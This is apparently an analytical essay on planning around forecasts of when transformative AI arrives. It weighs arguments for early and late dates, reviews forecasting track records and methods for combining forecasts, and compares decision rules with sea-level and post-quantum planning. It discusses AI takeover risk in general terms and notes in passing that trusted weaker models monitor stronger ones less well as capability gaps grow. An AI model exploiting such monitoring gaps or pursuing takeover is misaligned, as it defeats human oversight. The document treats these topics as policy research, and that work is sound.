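Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, tried to put numbers on this weighting. He started from the dates of the most important decisions about AI, since people will make some of them before any given milestone and some after it. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research forecaster, gave him a rough distribution for these dates, which runs noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for the automation of AI research. Levin then weighted each period by his estimate of its leverage.

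| Period | Greenblatt's share of important decisions | Levin's multiplier | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The weighting moves the median from about the start of 2035 to about the start of 2030. Levin took the multipliers from a 2024 survey of staff at the funder Coefficient Giving, which asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. With milder multipliers of 1.5 and two thirds, the median would fall at the end of 2032, so the guess about leverage matters here about as much as many disagreements over the forecast itself.

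### Arguments for early dates

If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each will have made more of a difference. If it arrives in 2040, governments and large institutions will have had time to take up the problem. This argument from neglect is probably the most popular one for planning around early dates, but it applies better to people's work than to money. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well without time to start projects or train researchers.

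Early arrival is also easier to plan for. Someone who expects AI within two years knows roughly which companies will build it, by what methods and under which governments. Someone preparing for 2040 has to guess, and such guesses can be badly wrong. Toby Ord points out in an essay for Forethought that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote it. But trained people, savings and working institutions stay useful even when the future is unexpected, so the difficulty of prediction is a much weaker argument against building general capacity for the 2040s than against making detailed plans for them.

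A separate argument is that early arrival is riskier. Taylor and MacAskill expect that if AI research becomes fully automated soon, AI will then improve very fast. The best available safety methods use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and they work less well when each model is far more capable than the last. However, today's models gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align. An early superintelligence would probably be built in a similar way, whereas a later one might not. Taylor and MacAskill still think the risk is higher on early dates. That raises leverage only if the risk is not close to 100%, as the pessimist's table shows.

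Finally, a planner can move from early work to late work more easily than the other way round. Suppose AI will arrive after either six years or twelve, with equal chances, and a team wants to give both cases the same effort. It should spend the first six years entirely on the early case, because if AI has not arrived by then, the team has another six for the late one. This argument is strong when the late work can wait. Delaney notes that some of it can't, such as building a community, which takes years and can't be rushed.

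### Arguments for late dates

If AI arrives later, resources have more time to grow. Taylor and MacAskill think the effective altruism community, a charitable movement that supplies many of the people and much of the money in AI safety, could keep growing by 10–25% a year. That would multiply its resources by two to six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. The evidence for this range is thin. The forum version of their note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, bases it on estimates that membership grew 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020 and that pledged money grew about 24% a year to 2021, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Other people's spending on AI safety would also grow over those eight years and might use up the best opportunities. A movement can also lose its money, its values or its members' interest.

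Many people in the field are young and will have more influence when they are senior, which is a reason for them to give more weight to later arrival dates. The opposite is true for people who already have senior posts, and the argument for later dates may also fail for the field as a whole. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies. Taylor and MacAskill expect them to have less access if governments take over the leading projects, and even less if the lead passes to China.

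Some work has to happen in sequence. A treaty may need years of talks, each round depending on the one before, and a new research field has to train its first students before they can train others. Adding staff would not speed this up much. Such work is valuable only if AI arrives late enough, which is a reason to start it early, so it competes with urgent work for the same people. Some political work may also have to wait for a change of government. Delaney gives the example of advocates who think the Trump administration is unlikely to listen to them.

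People disagree most about an argument concerning the quality of the future after AI arrives. If the best futures hold most of the value, and the world is more likely to reach them with more time to prepare, then effort should go to late arrival dates. Others reply that delay can also make the future worse. Authoritarian governments may gain ground in the meantime, and each extra year before superintelligence is another year in which a war or an engineered pandemic could do lasting damage.

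### The Forethought note

Taylor and MacAskill tried to weigh these arguments against each other. They considered three possible dates for the full automation of AI research and development and asked how much a given effort could achieve in each case, leaving aside how likely each date is.

If automation comes by the end of 2027, they think one of today's leading American companies will very probably build transformative AI. Governments will have adopted little AI by then, and there will be no binding treaty. If it comes by the end of 2035, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and society will have had years to get used to AI at the current level. If it comes by the end of 2045, they consider the United States and China about equally likely to lead. They also expect progress after automation to be slower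 in that case, which might leave time to put large numbers of human-level AI systems to work on safety.

They separate two ways of doing good. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and *v* the value of the future if the world avoids one, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value is p × v, so there are two ways to raise it:

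- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by *v*.
- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in *v* multiplied by *p*.

Preventing a takeover is worth less if the world was heading for a dictatorship anyway. People debating leverage often leave this out and consider only which arrival dates would let people reduce the risk most.

Each author estimated *v* for each date by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on the earlier items in the table having gone well.

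| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources) | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
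| Avoiding failures in how people reflect on their values and combine them | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

A future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

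The note also finds 2035 worth 1.93 times as much as 2045 for Taylor and 1.58 times for MacAskill. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, so his ratio should be about 1.75. The order of the dates stays the same.

The middle date comes out best partly because the main threat of concentrated power shifts from the United States to China. Taylor assumes that if the United States gains a decisive lead over all other countries, the chance that a small group seizes control is 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, since slower progress gives institutions more time to stop a coup. For China, that chance is about 50% at all three dates, but its chance of gaining such a lead rises from 10% to 30% to 50%. Multiplying each country's chance of gaining a lead by the chance of a seizure gives 19 percentage points of risk from the American route in 2027 and 5 from the Chinese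 route. By 2045, the American route contributes about 2 points and the Chinese route 25.

Even so, concentration of power explains little of the advantage of 2035 over 2027. With only the first two rows of the table, 2035 would be worth 4% more than 2027 for Taylor and 6% more for MacAskill. Almost all of the advantage comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. The 1.29 and 1.54 therefore depend mainly on the two questions for which they have the least evidence.

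Their recommendations depend on the type of work:

- People who can start work on takeover risk now, and already know the field well, should aim at the early end of a range of two to ten years. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that such people can reduce the risk enough more on early dates to outweigh the better future on later ones.
- Funders of the same work should aim at the later end, around 2035, because money takes time to spend well. If progress is slower, they may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers.
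- People trying to improve the future beyond preventing takeover should tentatively aim at ten years or more, such as 2045. The world is likelier to avoid a takeover on later dates, so their work is likelier to matter.

A planner still has to account for how likely each date is. In the running example, the chance of arrival is 2.9% during 2027 and 4.0% during 2035, so 2035 is about 1.4 times as likely. Given these probabilities and the note's ratios, a researcher choosing between the two years should pick 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 1.8 times as much for a 2027 arrival as for a 2035 one, using Taylor's numbers. With MacAskill's numbers, the threshold is 2.1 times. Under a forecast as early as Kokotajlo's, 2027 would be the more likely of the two years.

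Taylor and MacAskill present the work as a rough research note and doubt its results. They first expected later dates to have better futures, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing influence mattered. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. They stand by the method, which multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future. That is reasonable, because the multiplication is harder to dispute than the numbers.

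### Hedging or betting

Ord's essay for Forethought recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against early arrival by giving it more weight than its probability alone would justify. He thinks specialists in AI safety already hedge heavily in this way. He worries that they have gone beyond hedging and are now betting on early arrival, though he says he can't be sure, because nobody has a full picture of what everyone is working on. He thinks they probably do too little of the work that takes five years or more to pay off.

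In a comment on the forum copy of the Forethought essay, Greenblatt accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people in the field, or at least most of its talent, should still focus on early dates. Besides neglect, predictability and higher risk, he argues that people think more practically about events that are close. He also gives early arrival a high probability, with perhaps a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if it comes early. The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the field's effort should go to improving the future, and that such work has more leverage on late dates. He currently accepts neither premise but is very uncertain.

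Another reader of the essay disputes Ord's claim from the opposite side, arguing that specialists hedge poorly against early arrival. This reader thinks they put too much into solving alignment and too little into slowing AI down, and that most researchers working on other problems tacitly assume there will be time to use their results.

Ord conceded more in Robert Wiblin's interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded in July. He agreed that work aimed at early arrival dates is more concrete and more neglected, and that it covers the period when society is least prepared. But he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He argued that the chance of AI arriving first might reduce the expected value of a five-year project by 20% or even 50%, which matters little if the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much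 as a shorter one. He wants the field to cover every plausible date while individuals specialise.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Ord gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and Greenblatt gives 50% for the automation of AI research, which is an earlier milestone and so accounts for part of the gap. Suppose both accept Levin's multiplier of three for work that helps in the early cases. Compare a quick project, which is useful whenever AI arrives, with a five-year project that is useful only if AI takes longer than that. With *q* as the chance of arrival within five years, the slow project has to be better than the quick one by a factor of

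(3q + (1 − q)) / (1 − q).

The threshold is 1.75 for Ord and 4 for Greenblatt. Both should choose the slow project if it is ten times as good as the quick one, and the quick one if the slow project is only 1.5 times as good. They disagree about slow projects that are two or three times as good, and there may be many of those. The threshold also falls if quick work loses much of its value when AI comes late, so Greenblatt's case depends heavily on his claim that quick work transfers well.

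We can't tell from the formula whether the field is already putting too much into preparing for early arrival, because that depends on how its people and money are divided now. Ord says he doesn't know. Levin, who also favours early dates, suspects that the present division is not far from what his weights imply.

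## When the forecast itself cannot be trusted

A ministry that plans by the 10th percentile relies on the part of a forecast with the least evidence behind it. In the running example that percentile, 2.0 years, depends heavily on the spread, σ, which nobody can measure. If the ministry aims to be ready in 2.0 years and the correct spread is 1.5 instead of 1.16, the milestone has a 16% chance of arriving before then. With a spread of 0.8 the chance is 3%.

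Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland agree closely on the early percentile for the Automated Coder, but this is only partly reassuring because all three used versions of the same model and would share its mistakes.

### The record so far

In October 2026 Todd compared a range of recent forecasts, including his own, with what had happened since. He had made some of his as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

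| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
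| Share of work tasks that people do with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem of Millennium Prize rank (over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, when on the usual growth curve it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

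Superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised within six months took between six and eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

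It is less clear how much of this applies to arrival dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were somewhat too high on one coding test, 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test, and far too low on revenue for three companies ($16 billion forecast against $30.4 billion actual). People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. That makes sense if some of the latter group agree that test scores will rise quickly but doubt that the tests measure what matters.

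A longer record comes from a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions to resolve. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not cautious about all technology. Their accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a planner can't use the scores to choose whose view of the distant future to adopt.

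Two of the misses are closer to timeline forecasting, because people had put dates or deadlines on a single event. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, less than a year after that paper. Todd had given a 7% chance to a solution by the end of 2027.

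Both events fell in the early tail of most people's forecasts, which suggests that the early tails were too thin. But both surprises came from mathematics and probably have the same cause, so together they are little more evidence than one would be. If a planner concludes that events with a stated chance of 5% really happen 10% of the time, they can correct for this by using the published 5th percentile wherever the loss function gives the 10th. In the running example, this moves the readiness date from 2.0 years to 1.3. The planner should first check whether the forecaster has already made the correction. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, so anyone who also adjusts his later forecasts for them would be correcting twice.

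### Correcting a model by judgement

Forecasters who build models don't fully trust them either. In August, the AI Futures model with Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and published 60% and 80% instead. Some of his reasons for doubting the model pointed to earlier dates, such as its rough, months-old input data and the increased spending on AI he had since come to expect. But he gave more weight to his worries about unreliable AI behaviour becoming the bottleneck and about problems nobody had thought of.

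His correction amounts to giving the model 80% of the weight and leaving 20% for a slower world, in which the chances are only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

- by January 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- by January 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Lifland has some evidence that such corrections help. An earlier model of his gave December 2028 for a slightly harder milestone, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

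A correction towards later dates hardly moves the early percentiles, and neither does a small chance that the milestone never arrives. A correction towards earlier dates matters much more. If a planner thinks there is a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive within a year, the 10th percentile falls within that year, whatever the model predicts. Someone who plans by an early percentile should therefore spend most of their time on ways the model's dates could be too late.

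### Combining forecasts that disagree

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A planner who uses one typical expert's range therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty.

There are two common ways to combine several forecasts. A *mixture* averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date. The *median of quantiles* takes the middle forecaster's date for each percentile. Suppose three forecasters have lognormal distributions with medians of 3, 9 and 27 years, each with a spread of 0.8.

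| Years until arrival | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1.1 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Forecaster B | 3.2 | 9.0 | 25.1 |
| Forecaster C | 9.7 | 27.0 | 75.3 |
| Mixture | 1.9 | 9.0 | 43.5 |
| Median of quantiles | 3.2 | 9.0 | 25.1 |

Both methods give a median of nine years, but their 10th percentiles are more than a year apart. The median of quantiles does not depend on how early A expects the milestone, so the combined forecast would stay the same if A's median fell from three years to one.

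The same pattern appears in real data from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* On all six questions he plotted, the median gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. A quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski uses the median in his summary because it gives the same result for probabilities as for dates, but he has very low confidence that it is the better choice.

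He also considers taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which gives extreme answers much more influence than the ordinary average does. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, but if the lower one drops to 0.1%, the result drops to 1.0%. The same change lowers the ordinary average only from 5.5% to 5.05%. With the geometric mean, one very confident sceptic could nearly eliminate the early tail. The method failed in the survey because so many fitted answers were practically 0% or 100%.

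For choosing a readiness date, the mixture is better justified than the median. If the planner thinks each of the three forecasters is equally likely to be right, the expected loss under the mixture equals the average of the expected losses under their separate forecasts, so applying the percentile rule to the mixture still gives the best date. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But that test used short-run questions and did not cover the early tail of a forecast that spans decades.

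The wording of the question can matter as much as the method. Adamczewski reports that some researchers in the survey were asked how many years it would be until there was a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was five. Others were asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, and their median answer was 10%. The 10th percentile is therefore five years away under one wording and ten under the other, and no method of averaging can determine which is right.

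### Choosing a plan without agreed probabilities

Some planners stop looking for the right distribution, as California's coastal planners did when they gave up exact probabilities for sea-level rise. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), describes *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Several decision rules are meant to work in that situation.

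Suppose a ministry has three plans. A crash programme is expensive but makes the ministry ready whenever AI arrives. A steady programme costs less but won't be ready if AI arrives early (within five years). Waiting leads to a small loss only if AI arrives late. The table gives invented losses, with the *regret* in brackets. A plan's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss among the three plans for the same arrival date.

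| Plan | Early | Middling | Late | Largest regret | Expected loss at 20%, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 30 (0) | 30 (15) | 30 (25) | 25 | 30 |
| Steady programme | 70 (40) | 15 (0) | 15 (10) | 40 | 26 |
| Waiting | 100 (70) | 60 (45) | 5 (0) | 70 | 40.5 |

Under *minimax regret*, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the ministry chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. It can identify that plan, the crash programme, without using probabilities.

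The main objection to the rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change which option it recommends. Suppose an official suggests disbanding the country's existing AI safety staff, which would lose 150 if AI arrives early and 100 if the timing is middling, but save 15 if it arrives late. Nobody would choose this, since its largest regret is 120. But the best possible result for late arrival is now a saving of 15, which raises the crash programme's regret in that case from 25 to 45. The steady programme's largest regret is still 40, so the ministry should now prefer it. The economist Klaus Nehring defends this dependence on context, arguing that a robust choice can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. Even so, a minister would find it hard to explain to a parliament why a rejected proposal had changed the policy.

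If the ministry is willing to give early arrival a 20% chance, middling 30% and late 50%, the steady programme has the lowest expected loss. Let *p* be the chance of early arrival. The crash programme always costs 30. The steady programme costs 70 if AI arrives early and 15 otherwise, so its expected loss is

70p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 55p.

This equals 30 when p = 15/55, or about 27%. Above 27% the crash programme is best. Below it the steady programme is best, unless late arrival is so likely that waiting wins. (If the chance of early arrival is 10%, waiting wins only when the chance of late arrival is above about 79%.)

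The ministry can therefore focus on whether the probability of arrival within five years is above or below 27%, rather than argue about the whole distribution. Forecasts of 5%, 12% and 20% differ by a factor of four, but all are below the threshold and so rule out the crash programme. Choosing the wrong programme also adds little cost when the probability is near the threshold. At the running example's probability of 31%, the steady programme costs 32 and the crash programme costs 30.

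Even with a threshold, the choice of programme can depend on how the forecasts are combined. The mixture of forecasts from A, B and C gives a 33% chance of arrival within five years, which favours the crash programme, but the median of their probabilities is 23%, which favours the steady one. The threshold also depends on the losses. If the crash programme carried a loss of 40 instead of 30, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of arrival within five years were above 45%.

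Another approach keeps probabilities but allows more than one set of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, started from a well-known puzzle about betting. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain that. Their choice makes sense if they consider many possible mixtures and judge each bet by the least favourable. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

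J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of probability distributions that the person takes seriously, u is utility and E_P is the average under distribution P. The person chooses the option with the highest J. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they were following this rule. One condition is that someone who is indifferent between two bets never thinks it worse to hold a mixture of the two.

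Suppose the ministry takes seriously every forecast that puts early arrival between 10% and 35% and middling arrival at 30%. The steady programme's worst expected loss is then 34, at the 35% end, so the ministry chooses the crash programme. If the highest forecast were 25%, the steady programme's worst expected loss would be 29, and the ministry would choose it instead. Because the choice depends only on the highest forecast, a single forecaster who says 35% can commit the ministry to the crash programme even if everyone else says 10%, where the crash programme's expected loss is 30 and the steady one's is 20.5. The ministry then has to decide whose forecasts to include, and the theorem can't settle that.

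*Robust decision making*, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, relies more on computers. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most of them, rather than the best plan for one expected future. They then search for scenarios in which the plan fails, improve it and repeat. The resulting plans often change as new information arrives.

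*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of the method on climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions, and scored each policy by its regret. They also worked out which probabilities would favour which policy. The combination did better than the tax alone when heavy climate damage and departures from classical economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. The 27% threshold is the equivalent result for the ministry.

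Mogensen and Thorstad explain that a measure of robustness may bring back the probabilities that the method was meant to avoid. Suppose the ministry counts a plan as good enough when its regret is below 20. The crash programme passes for early and middling arrival, and the steady programme passes for middling and late, so they tie at two out of three. If an analyst splits "early" into two scenarios, the crash programme leads by three to two. Splitting "late" instead puts the steady programme ahead. Counting scenarios gives each of them equal weight, which in effect treats them as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think the method's defenders may have an answer. For the ministry, the safest use of the method is to find out where a plan fails and then argue openly about how likely those conditions are.

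### The case against using the probabilities at all

The best-known attack on using AI forecasts in policy is about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, rather than about timelines. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a government must be able to explain why it restricts people's freedom. An insurer can justify a probability from thousands of past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike from the many small impacts they have observed, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves the forecasters' own judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of AI experts put the risk by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

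A good track record isn't enough reason to trust such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take around a hundred million scored forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

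Timeline forecasts are less exposed to this criticism. If events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen 20% of the time, about 70 independent forecasts would usually be enough to detect the error. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, since skill at predicting earlier milestones is some evidence of skill at predicting later ones. They object to how the milestones are defined. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with that figure, but the question defined parity by performance in exams, which they think is little evidence of ability to do real work.

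Two problems remain for timelines. AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together, so 70 questions about them amount to far fewer than 70 independent tests. Transformative AI, like extinction, also has no close precedent. Better forecasters may not solve this soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill carries over to other kinds.

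In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of Metaculus replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that stated probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has been right, and that such probabilities work well alongside scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay, answered that if the estimates are so unreliable, governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. In the ministry's table, this means a policy has to pass in the "early" column as well as the "late" one.

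A more general reply is that every plan implies some probability. A ministry that refuses to estimate the chance of early arrival still acts as if it were below 27% when it adopts the steady programme, or above 27% when it adopts the crash programme. A critic can fairly say that the 27% rests on invented losses, so the choice reveals only a combined judgement about losses and probabilities. But the ministry still has to make that judgement, and it can defend "less than about one in four" in public without claiming to know the whole distribution. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation then applies to a much smaller claim, which the ministry may be able to justify.

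## How other fields choose a percentile

Officials in several older fields already plan by a chosen percentile and have had to defend that choice to the people who pay. The clearest example is coastal planning in California, where from 2018 to 2024 the state told cities and agencies which part of the sea-level forecast to use for each type of project.

### California's sea-level tiers

Before 2018, California's guidance gave three sea-level scenarios but not their likelihoods. The state's scientific advisers then pressed for probabilities. The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea-Level Rise Guidance* (2018) sorted projects into three tiers by how much damage an underestimate would do and how easily the project could adapt. The heights in the table are for San Francisco, in feet above sea level in 2000, and assume greenhouse-gas emissions stay high.

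| Risk aversion | Example | Level to use | Chance of a higher sea | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unpaved coastal trail | Top of the "likely range" | 17% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Medium-high | Coastal housing | 1-in-200 level | 0.5% | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Extreme | Coastal power plant | H++ scenario | Not stated | 2.7 | 10.2 |

The "likely range" is the middle 66% of the distribution, so there is a 17% chance that the sea rises above it. No tier used the median, which was 2.5 feet for 2100. The council could not give a probability for H++, a scenario in which the West Antarctic ice sheet loses ice very fast, but still wanted planners to consider it for long-lived, high-stakes projects.

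Under the cost-ratio rule, anyone who builds a trail to the 17% level is treating a foot too little as about five times as bad as a foot too much. Anyone who builds housing to the 0.5% level is treating it as 199 times as bad.

These are percentiles of height on a fixed date, but the council also published the chance that the sea reaches a fixed height by each date. For a San Francisco site that floods once the sea is two feet higher, the chance that the sea reaches that height is 3% by 2060, 13% by 2070, 34% by 2080 and 55% by 2090. Linear interpolation puts the 10th percentile in 2067 and the median in about 2088. The site's owner has to choose a date from this range, just as a ministry preparing for AI has to choose one from a timeline forecast.

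People often asked the California Coastal Commission, which regulates building on the coast, why housing should allow for a sea level rise with a 0.5% chance. Batha (2019) gave the commission's answer in *Rationale for using the "medium-high risk aversion" sea level rise scenario*. One reason was that state guidance recommended this level, which explains the commission's policy but not the choice of 0.5%. Batha also argued that homes are hard to adapt and that underestimating sea level rise could lead to the loss of valuable property and even lives.

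The memo's most useful point is that a developer can evaluate a scenario without building for it. The developer has to work out what the 0.5% sea level would do to a house, but may design the house for a lower level if there is a plan for faster rise. The commission often makes owners accept the risk and agree in advance on conditions for removing the building. Separating evaluation from construction makes the 0.5% level much easier to defend, because an engineer's analysis costs far less than higher foundations. The cost ratio is therefore far higher for studying a scenario than for building to it, so it is reasonable to study the 0.5% level and build to the 5% level.

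Batha also argued that the true chance was probably above 0.5%, because the climate models behind the figure left out new research on melting ice sheets. That argument looks weaker now. The California Ocean Protection Council's *State of California Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) dropped the H++ scenario, which rested partly on the same research, because H++ was higher than the best available science now supports. The council replaced it with five scenarios. The heights here are statewide averages in feet.

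| Scenario | 2050 | 2100 | The council's view of its likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1.0 | On the lower edge of what is plausible |
| Intermediate-Low | 0.6 | 1.6 | Bottom of the most likely range for 2100 |
| Intermediate | 0.8 | 3.1 | Top of the most likely range for 2100 |
| Intermediate-High | 1.0 | 4.9 | In line with other plausible high-end estimates |
| High | 1.2 | 6.6 | No statement possible |

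The extreme case for 2100 therefore fell by more than three feet in six years. A worst case with no probability attached depends on current research as much as any percentile does, even though it can look like a fixed physical limit.

Probabilities still had a role after the switch to scenarios. The California Ocean Protection Council's *Summary of Public Comments and Revisions* (2024) reports that some commenters on the draft objected that planning for the High scenario would cost too much. The council kept that scenario for the most risk-averse projects but added a table of probabilities to the instructions. It also conceded that the High scenario would not always be feasible or necessary, and recommended the Intermediate scenario for near-term work in every tier.

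That concession matters little on the coast, where the sea rises only 0.8 feet by 2040 even in the High scenario. Coastal planners can build for the next few decades with some confidence and decide what to assume about 2100 when they know more. AI planners can't put off their worst case, because it is an early arrival date.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers face a problem closer to the AI one, since they too are waiting for a machine whose arrival date nobody knows. Much internet encryption depends on calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in any useful time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. A big enough quantum computer could finish them. Replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, already exist, but installing them in every bank, hospital and ministry takes years. In the meantime, an enemy can copy encrypted messages and store them to decrypt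 once the machine is built.

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo, put the resulting deadline into one line. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z,

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. The two times add up because the last message under the old encryption goes out after *y* years and then has to stay secret for another *x*. An agency that needs five years to switch and keeps secrets for ten is safe only if the machine is more than fifteen years away.

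The agency can estimate *x* and *y*, but it has only a distribution for *z*. Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The experts chose from bands of probability, so their average answers are ranges: a 28–49% chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years and a 51–70% chance within fifteen. The agency will therefore probably see some of its secrets exposed. Even if it could switch overnight, the chance of exposure would be 28–49%, because today's messages would still need protection for ten years. Switching faster also reduces the number of messages at risk, which the inequality does not show.

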